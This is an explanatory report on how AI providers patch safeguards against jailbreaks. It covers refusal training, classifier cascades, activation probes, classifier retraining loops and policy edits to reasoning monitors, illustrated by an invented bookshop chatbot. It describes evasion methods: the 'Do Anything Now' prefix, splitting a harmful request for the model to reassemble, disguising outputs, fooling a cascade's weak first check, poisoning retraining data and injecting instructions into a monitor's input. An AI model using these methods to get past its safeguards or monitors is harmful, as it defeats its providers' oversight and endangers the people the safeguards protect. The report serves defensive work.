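# Fast patching of AI safeguards: test-time reasoning, classifier retraining and new jailbreaks

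## What is a jailbreak, and why do safeguards need repeated repair?

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computer networks. They also add other systems that monitor for the same requests. These protections are called safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. Usually the user wraps the forbidden request in extra text. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an example from the first days of ChatGPT. Users could add a passage known as "Do Anything Now" to almost any question to get an answer that the model would otherwise have withheld.

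Jailbreaks have become much harder to find since then, but people still find them. Each time, the provider has to repair the safeguards, and anyone who knows the jailbreak can use it until the repair takes effect.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks matter far more than others. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts them by what they unlock. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a novel. To be safe, the shop also blocks questions that come close to an ending, such as what the last chapter is called.

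A minor jailbreak gets the chatbot to list the titles of final chapters, which the shop blocks only as a precaution. Anthropic calls this extra blocked area the safety margin. With a narrow harmful jailbreak, the user learns who the murderer is in one detective story, but the same trick fails on every other book. A universal jailbreak is a passage that the user can paste in front of any question to get the ending of any novel in the shop.

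Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the word for jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. By that definition, a prompt that works for all hacking requests but no biology requests can count as universal. On CNAS's proposed scale, the same prompt would rank in the middle, below one that works across several fields.

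Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange has to do extra work every time and gets worse results. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is.

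### One request, several layers

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to link several software flaws into a working attack. The response depends partly on the account, because vetted security researchers can get a more permissive configuration. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes giving accounts that the company rates as higher risk a model that refuses more.

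The model itself may then decline, because OpenAI trained it to. This is refusal training, and it is the layer that most users notice.

Separate systems screen both the request and the answer. A fast classifier, meaning a model trained on labelled examples to sort content, checks whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks high-risk material. This arrangement is called a cascade: a check that uses little computing power runs on all traffic, and a more demanding one runs only on the conversations the first check flags. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If these look like the start of a harmful answer, the system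 pauses the text while another check assesses it.

The last layer works over a longer period, with automated systems looking for patterns across conversations. Accounts that pass a set level of risk go to closer review, sometimes by people, and OpenAI can then restrict or ban them. Some misuse is visible only at this layer because, as OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a user can spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products, and combine them into something harmful.

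Anthropic's screening has a similar design. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a trained classifier then examines whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. On most of the company's products, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

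On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, refused 59% of requests without help from the other layers. On a separate set of difficult cyber cases, the screening cascade caught 80.6%. If the two layers failed independently, about 8% of attacks would get past both (41% times 19.4%). This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different tests and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may well hide it from the monitor too, and an attacker will keep whichever prompts get past every layer. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that their mistakes coincide less often.

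### What a threshold trades away

A classifier typically gives each piece of content a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Recall is the share of harmful content that the safeguard catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless content that it wrongly blocks.

The bookshop can serve again. Say that customers send its chatbot 10,000 questions, and 100 of them are attempts to extract an ending. These invented counts show what three thresholds might do:

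| Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Harmless allowed | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70 | 30 | 20 | 9,880 | 70% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 | 90% | 2% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 8,910 | 98% | 10% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one stops eight more attempts but blocks 792 more innocent customers, or 99 for each extra attempt stopped. This happens because harmful questions are rare, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many errors. At the low threshold, about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes.

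Recall therefore means little by itself, because any classifier reaches 100% if it blocks everything. OpenAI published the 80.6% recall for its cyber cascade without a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how often it blocks harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra, measured both. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it let through fell from 99% to 95.3%, so wrongful refusals rose from about 1% to nearly 5%.

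Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking requests to create a safety margin. It blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that an attack has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would find it frustrating. The margin can be reduced later, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the biology classifier triggered on many fewer harmless requests.

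### Why the gaps keep coming back

Hardly anyone in the field expects a provider to find and fix every jailbreak. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It compared them to flaws in ordinary software, which every program also has, but added that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

That difference probably comes from how the two kinds of system are made. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code, change them and check that the fault has gone, but a safeguard that has learned from examples has no such lines. CNAS explains that machine learning approximates a boundary between allowed and forbidden content from the training data, and that no model extends this boundary perfectly to content unlike its examples. Developers cannot test every possible prompt, because users can phrase a request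 in any language, tone, format or fictional setting, over as many messages as they like. A repair moves the boundary near the known attack but may not move it near a variant, a new attack that keeps the main idea and changes the form.

Attackers also improve, and the balance between attack and defence can shift within months, as it did in 2026. In January, according to CNAS, Anthropic's newest defence withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks without a universal jailbreak. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an automated method that improves an attack using only the system's responses. By April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It found more in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, though OpenAI had given the testers the exact policy wording and the monitor's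 reasoning, which ordinary attackers do not have. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

Old attacks tend to stop working. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post by the security vendor 0DIN, counts how many of the firm's known jailbreaks still worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The decline is real progress against known techniques but weak evidence about unknown ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it reran historical jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection, but its searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and these needed their own fixes.

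New models also change what needs guarding. A stronger model may give an attacker dangerous help where a weaker model's answer was useless. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks. Some safeguards don't carry over to new models. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between them. The need for protection can also fall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

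If safeguards can't be perfect, the sensible aim is to make attacks difficult and keep them difficult. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the policy group ARI, describes all security as an endless cycle of adaptation. Safeguards therefore need routine repair, and the speed of repair matters.

### Two routes of repair, and the time they take

A provider can retrain the classifier on examples of the new attack, which adjusts its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it marks such content as forbidden. Or, without changing the monitor's weights, the provider can edit the written policy or examples that a reasoning monitor (a model like OpenAI's safety reasoner) reads each time it judges a conversation.

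OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts traditional classifiers with reasoning monitors. Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples without showing it the policy behind the labels, so they have to retrain it when the policy changes. A reasoning monitor takes the policy as an input, and OpenAI reports that it can update policies faster this way than by retraining.

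That saving applies to only one part of the exposure window, the time from an attacker's first use of a jailbreak until a fix for it is in force. The window has five stages:

- Detection: the provider learns that the jailbreak exists, from its own monitoring, a hired tester or an outside report.
- Diagnosis: staff reproduce the attack, try variants of it and judge how serious it is.
- Fix: they retrain the classifier or edit the policy.
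- Testing: they check that the fix stops the attack, and rerun a regression set, a store of old attacks and harmless requests, to see whether the change broke anything.
- Rollout: the new version reaches every product and server that needs it.

Providers have been working on several of these stages. To detect jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to report them and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe cases, it plans to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms their severity.

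In a hypothetical case, detection takes 14 days, diagnosis one, a fix by retraining five, testing two and rollout one, for a total of 23. Replacing the retraining with a policy edit that takes an hour shortens the window to a little over 18 days. If the provider instead keeps the slow fix but detects the attack in one day, the window drops to 10 days. The policy edit would cut the window roughly in half only after this improvement in detection, when the fix accounts for five of the 10 days.

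## How is a gap closed by retraining a classifier?

To retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak, the provider has to collect examples of the attack, along with similar requests that the classifier should allow. Producing those examples and checking the retrained classifier can take longer than the training itself.

### The retraining loop

Suppose customers of the bookshop discover that its chatbot gives away endings when they ask for them as crossword clues. The shop's engineers would work through seven steps:

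1. Confirm the report. Staff rerun the attack, check that it really gets an ending, and write down what makes it work.
2. Generate examples. A handful of reported prompts would teach the classifier those prompts and little else, so the engineers add variants with other puzzles, languages and novels. They also add harmless near-matches, such as a crossword clue about an author's surname. Without these, the classifier may learn to block crosswords.
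3. Label each example as allowed or forbidden.
4. Train the classifier on the new examples, usually mixed with the old ones so that it keeps what it learned before.
5. Set the threshold again, because the new version may score the same content differently.
6. Test the new version on variants that were not in the training data, then on the regression set.
7. Roll it out, and check that the live system really does stop the text when the classifier objects.

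People used to do most of this by hand. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the process at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a safety classifier for business chatbots. Staff labelled a fresh batch of examples, trained the classifier, inspected its failures and repeated the cycle, usually several times. Each new threat took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle three or four a month. Sangfor has since automated most of the loop, and a typical round now takes about 16 hours:

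| Step | Hours | Who or what does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the threat and assemble examples | 2 | Staff |
| Generate about 4,000 training examples | 5 | Language models |
| Check the labels and select examples | 3 | Language models and the current classifier |
| Train the new version | 6 | Eight H100 processors |

Some threats need a further stage of training, which adds about eight hours. The 16 hours start when staff begin work on the threat, so they exclude the time the attack went unnoticed. They also include no separate entry for release review.

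### From a written list to training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers automate the second and third steps. Their "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content a classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the names of common medicines.

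A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Each example gets its label from the kind of content the model was told to write, so nobody has to label it by hand. The system then translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps some in known jailbreak formats. These changes preserve the meaning, so the labels still apply. A model also composes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Finally, the engineers add large pools of ordinary harmless requests to keep false positives down.

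The engineers use this material to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier makes a new prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of requests that tend to look more harmful than they are.

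With this method, a provider can respond to a new kind of harm by editing the list, or to a new jailbreak by adding the technique to the data generation. Neither change affects live conversations until the provider has generated new examples and retrained the classifier.

In automated tests, a Claude model with these classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model with refusal training alone. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

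In the better-known test, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. They were attacking an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and so was far too strict to release. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Only a test of the whole live system will reveal this kind of fault. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

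### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text and have the model put it together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both.

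The exchange classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a lightweight classifier in front of it, in a cascade, and later replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. Paid red-teamers attacked all four systems. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

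| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%.

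The saving in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. But if attempts succeed independently, that same rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the last system and the two before it is even smaller. The bounty programme may also well miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. According to a footnote on the cascade of two classifiers, no jailbreak from the programme answered every question in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

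### How a linear probe works

Every layer of a model produces thousands of activations for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

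Two changes to the training made the probes much better. The first averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the probe. In the second, Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. They do this because each label applies to a whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving harmless scores to the harmless sentences that may open a harmful exchange.

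The probe also makes different mistakes from the larger classifier, so combining their scores works better than using either alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar benefit in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They sent only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than having Flash judge every case, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

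A cascade gives attackers a new target, the weak first check. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, points out that if an attacker can get this check to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger check.

### Do cheap probes close the speed gap?

Probes take little compute to train or run. The Gemma probe would have about 190,000 weights, while a fine-tuned language model has billions. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on about a quarter of their data, because using more made no difference, and could train several versions at once on the same activations.

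Small probes can also be accurate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one with about 350,000 parameters for the AI company Reflection AI. It is slightly more complex than a linear probe because it keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in cyber conversations, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Both had thresholds that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. The probe also cut the estimated success rate of attacks on the company's model from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the team measured this by replaying earlier attacks, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

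Alfano and colleagues used language models for all the labelling. For each passage, a model works through a fixed set of questions about the policy. If an answer is unclear, the model moves on to more specific questions or follows both possible answers, and the passage gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. Another model plays the attacker and produces many of the conversations. This takes a lot of compute, but it happens before deployment.

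Sangfor's timings give a rough idea of how much time a probe could save. If training were instant, a round would take 10 hours instead of 16, all spent confirming the threat and generating, checking and selecting examples. A probe therefore removes most of the delay caused by training. Retraining still differs from a policy edit mainly because it needs thousands of labelled examples.

A probe can also become less reliable when its inputs or the model it guards change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost over ten times as much. A new probe design solved much of this problem, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how a probe's false-positive rate changes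 when the model is updated but the threshold is not. Fine-tuning for safety shifted the rate more than comparable general fine-tuning, so a provider that teaches its model to refuse a new attack may have to recheck the probe as well.

### Retraining without new human labels

A classifier that isn't retrained misses more jailbreaks over time, because the attacks change. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

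They then tried retraining the classifier every week without new human labels. Each week the current classifier labelled the latest prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the weekly versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the classifier that was never retrained. Retraining on the true labels also gave 99.7%, so human labelling would not have improved the detection rate in this test.

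Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only while attacks change slowly. If each new jailbreak resembles the previous ones, the current classifier will label it correctly, and training on it prepares the next version for later jailbreaks. The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues used one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, the classifier caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without any retraining.

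The self-trained classifier missed most jailbreaks of two machine-generated kinds that were absent from the data. Counting only attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Active monitoring, a separate method in *JailbreaksOverTime*, caught 51% and 79%. It starts from prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, separates the wrapping from the request, and tries the same wrapping on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak. Active monitoring did worse than the classifier on familiar attacks, so it is probably best used to find new attacks for the next round of training.

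The 99.7% figure probably overstates how well self-labelling works. Around 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse 76 prompts from one website, each time with a different harmful request. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the classifier. An attacker who could test prompts against it would keep the ones it lets through. The classifier would then label those prompts harmless, and the next version would learn the mistake.

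### One round of a self-evolving guardrail

In August 2026, Ming and colleagues published an account of Sangfor's automated loop, in which people decide what counts as a threat. They call the loop's classifier a guardrail, and it is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Two kinds of failure can trigger a round of retraining. The first is a new jailbreak technique that puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Staff collect these techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. The second is a plainly worded request for a kind of harmful content that the guardrail was not trained to catch. Customers report most of these gaps, but software also searches for them by comparing the meaning of each conversation with the ten closest training examples and setting aside conversations that are unusually far from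 them. When at least 30 similar conversations accumulate, staff decide whether they represent a new harm.

Gambling was one of the harms the guardrail had not learned about. The original version caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless requests on the same subject.

Staff described the boundary, which forbade coaching someone to bet but allowed discussing gambling as a social problem, and supplied at least 30 examples. A generation agent, a program built on language models, then wrote about 4,000 examples. All the harmless ones were close to the boundary, so that the guardrail could not classify them correctly by topic alone. For a new jailbreak technique, the agent instead derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to ordinary requests whose labels are already known.

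Next, a validation agent checked each label against the boundary staff had drawn and had the current guardrail classify every example eight times. The agent kept every example the guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones, for a total of 2,740. When the easy examples were left out of the training data, the retrained guardrail wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.5% when they were included.

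A routing agent then trained a new version on the data from every round so far and used its F1 score to choose the next step. The F1 score combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct, and its maximum is 100. A version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the agent sends the round back for new data, and anything in between leads to extra training. Staff take over after a second failure. The gambling version scored 98.6, with a recall of 98.9%, and needed no extra training.

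Ming and colleagues tested the system on six threats in turn, using nine sets of test cases. Six sets came mainly from real customer traffic and three from published jailbreak methods. After all six rounds, the guardrail scored between 96 and 99 on the traffic sets, partly because a version needs 95 to go into service. On the published jailbreaks, which are a more independent test, it scored 92 to 97, up from 71 to 82 at the start. However, these three sets contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the guardrail blocks harmless ones. On six general safety benchmarks, no score ended more than 0.3 points below its starting value.

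Between April and June 2026, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats at Sangfor. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples are also weak. A bigger limitation is that the loop handles only single requests or single question-and-answer pairs, so it would not learn from an attack spread over many messages.

*Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, found that attackers can also corrupt a classifier in an automated loop by planting poisoned examples among the attacks it retrains on. The paper tests two defences on Rapid Response, a method that turns a few new attacks into training data by generating variants of them. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic's safeguards also use this method. In the first defence, a language model screens the reported attacks before variants are generated. It missed about 10% of the poisoned reports and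 wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The second defence generates the variants with a model trained to resist manipulation. In one test, poisoning had made the classifier block 98% of harmless requests on one subject, and this defence reduced that to zero. The test used fixed attacks, though, and an attacker who adapted to the defence could probably do better. Sangfor relies on its staff, who must confirm every threat before a round begins. Ming and colleagues kept this step, which takes about two hours a round, because it makes the loop hard to poison.

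## How is a gap closed by changing what a reasoning monitor reads?

A reasoning monitor reads a written policy and a conversation, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. The provider's software uses the verdict to decide whether to show the answer, block it or send it for review. The monitor reads the policy again with every conversation, so new wording takes effect on the next conversation it judges.

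As OpenAI explains, a traditional classifier infers the policy from what the forbidden examples have in common and how they differ from the allowed ones, without reading the policy itself.

OpenAI calls its own reasoning monitor Safety Reasoner. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that are built the same way and that anyone can download and run. The larger has 117 billion parameters and, according to OpenAI, fits on a single H100 processor. A developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions to a model, and the content to judge in the user message. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model returns its reasoning separately from its verdict, so staff can read the reasoning while the software acts on the verdict.

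The content under review may contain instructions, such as a line telling the monitor to mark everything as allowed. OpenAI therefore trained the models to follow the system message over the user message when the two conflict, with mixed success. In one test, user messages tried to make the models print a phrase that the system message had forbidden. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model resisted 73% of these attempts and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the general-purpose models they were based on. This suggests that an attacker could jailbreak the monitor itself, although the test didn't involve judging content against a policy.

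### How a monitor learns to apply rules written later

A model won't reliably follow a new policy just because it is in the prompt. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes one of the newer monitors, says this is because safety models with fixed categories often learn to label text by how it looks, and keep doing so when the rules change. In *DynaGuard* (2025), Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety model that accepts custom categories, on business rules and other policies outside the usual safety topics. Its F1 score was only 13.1 out of 100. The test was hard, with violations spread over several messages and users who tried to talk the chatbot out of its rules, but a score that low means the model was barely using the policies.

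OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. In each task, the model read a policy and some content, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It earned a reward when the verdict matched the judgement of human experts. According to OpenAI, this taught the model to reason from the policy to the verdict, which helps it apply newly written policies.

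The explanation is plausible if the training tasks cover many different policies. A model that memorised one boundary would then lose rewards when the policy changed, unlike one that read the policy. There is some evidence that the training helped. In an internal OpenAI test that requires a model to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from.

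Hoover and colleagues pursued variety more directly by writing about 500 rules by hand, using language models to expand them to 5,000, and combining these into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation to judge. Language models label most accurately when they consider one rule at a time, so a large model checked each conversation against each rule separately. They then trained DynaGuard to apply the whole policy in one pass, which is harder. None of the test rules appeared in training, so the test measured whether DynaGuard could apply new rules. The version with 8 billion parameters outscored GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model given the same policies.

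*SingGuard* addresses the shortcut by training on the same content under different rules. The bookshop's policy forbids the sentence "the gardener did it", but a website that helps students revise for literature exams would allow it. A model that sees both cases in training can't label both correctly from the sentence alone. SingGuard also shuffles the order of the rules, varies the category titles and adds rules outside the original list, recomputing the label each time.

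DynaGuard can either reason before its verdict or give the verdict straight away, and the F1 scores of the two modes differed by only 1.3 points. So the policy in the input makes repair without training possible, and a monitor can use that policy without writing out any reasoning. For a repair, the reasoning is mainly useful because it may show engineers why an attack got through.

### The crossword gap, closed with an edit

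Suppose the bookshop had used a reasoning monitor instead of a classifier when customers began asking for endings in the form of crossword clues. The policy, the monitor's reasoning and the test results below are invented, but the method follows OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

The guide recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions of the main terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what is safe, and four to six short examples near the boundary. Each rule has a label so the monitor can cite the rule it applied.

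A customer asks the chatbot for the solution to "Killer in *Quill House* (5)". The chatbot correctly answers "BAKER", and the monitor lets it through. Staff reproduce the attack and read the monitor's reasoning: "The customer wants the solution to a crossword clue. S3 allows help with puzzles. The answer is a surname and describes no events, so E1 does not apply."

This points to two faults in the policy, which the monitor applied sensibly. Rule E1 forbids only descriptions of an ending, and the policy doesn't specify which rule takes precedence when a puzzle's solution is an ending.

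Staff shouldn't fully trust the reasoning, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A simple check is to temporarily delete S3 and rerun the same conversation. If the verdict stays the same, S3 was not the whole cause.

The engineers' first attempt is a new rule that forbids solving any puzzle about a novel. It stops the attack. They then rerun the regression set, which holds 60 old attacks and 500 harmless questions, and find that the monitor now blocks 14 of the harmless ones. All 14 are ordinary puzzle questions, such as a clue about an author's surname. The second attempt changes E1 instead:

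| Part of the policy | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Decide whether the chatbot's answer gives away the ending of a novel. Return 1 or 0, the rule that applies and a one-sentence reason. | No change |
| Definition | "Ending" means the events of the last chapter and the identity of any culprit. | No change |
| Violates (1) | E1: The answer describes the ending of a novel. | E1: The answer reveals the ending of a novel in any form, including as the solution to a puzzle. E1 overrides every S rule. |
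| Safe (0) | S1: The answer describes the opening, setting or characters. S2: The answer gives facts about the author or the edition. S3: The answer helps with a puzzle or game. | No change |
| Examples | "The gardener did it." (1, E1) "They marry in the last chapter." (1, E1) "The story opens in Venice." (0, S1) "The author was born in Leeds." (0, S2) | The same four, plus: "The solution to 'Killer in *Quill House* (5)' is BAKER." (1, E1) "The solution to 'Author of *Quill House* (5)' is MARSH." (0, S3) |

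The two new examples have almost the same form and differ only in what they reveal, which is the distinction the monitor has to draw. They serve the same purpose as the harmless near-matches in the retraining loop, but here one example of each kind is enough for a first attempt.

On the second run, the monitor blocks the attack and all 60 old ones, and it allows all 500 harmless questions. The engineers also try variants that the policy doesn't mention, such as an anagram, a quiz question and a clue in French. These variants matter more than the original attack because the wording "in any form" relies on the monitor recognising the same thing in another disguise. If a variant gets through, the engineers read the reasoning again and revise the policy.

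The engineers then deploy the policy by replacing the old text on each server, without changing the model's weights. If customers complain about wrongful blocks, the engineers can restore the old text. OpenAI's guide also suggests trying alternative wordings on live traffic before choosing one.

Good policy writing for a monitor resembles good policy writing for people. The guide recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes priority, and sending unclear cases to a person. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works best. Repairs make the policy longer. If each added a new clause and two examples totaling 80 tokens, six repairs would nearly double a 500-token policy. Someone therefore has to prune and merge the rules periodically, and rerun the regression set after each edit. Splitting the rules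 into separate policies doesn't solve the problem if the monitor reads them all together, because OpenAI found that each added policy lowers accuracy slightly.

### How much faster is an edit?

OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner lets it update policies in production "in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier", but its announcement gives no figure. The user guide makes a stronger claim, that developers can update or test new policies instantly. Replacing the text is instant, but people still need time to write a rule, find that it blocks harmless requests such as crosswords, and write a better one.

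Going by Sangfor's timings, a policy edit would skip 14 of the 16 hours in a typical round of retraining. Staff would still need the other two hours to confirm the threat and collect examples, plus time to draft and test the edit. As a rough estimate, an edit could plausibly take a few hours, compared with most of a day for retraining. The time saved would shrink if the policy needed many drafts or the regression set was large, since a reasoning monitor has to generate reasoning for every stored case.

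An edit also needs far fewer examples than retraining a classifier. According to OpenAI, the method does especially well when a harm is new or changing, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. Both conditions usually hold when someone first discovers a jailbreak. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so an edit may serve as a first repair while developers collect the data to retrain a classifier.

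A written policy is easy to loosen as well as to tighten. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns how people use the model. A provider could respond to a severe jailbreak in the same way, with a broad rule in the first hour and a narrower one the next day. In the bookshop example, that would mean blocking all puzzles about novels overnight, including those from a few innocent customers.

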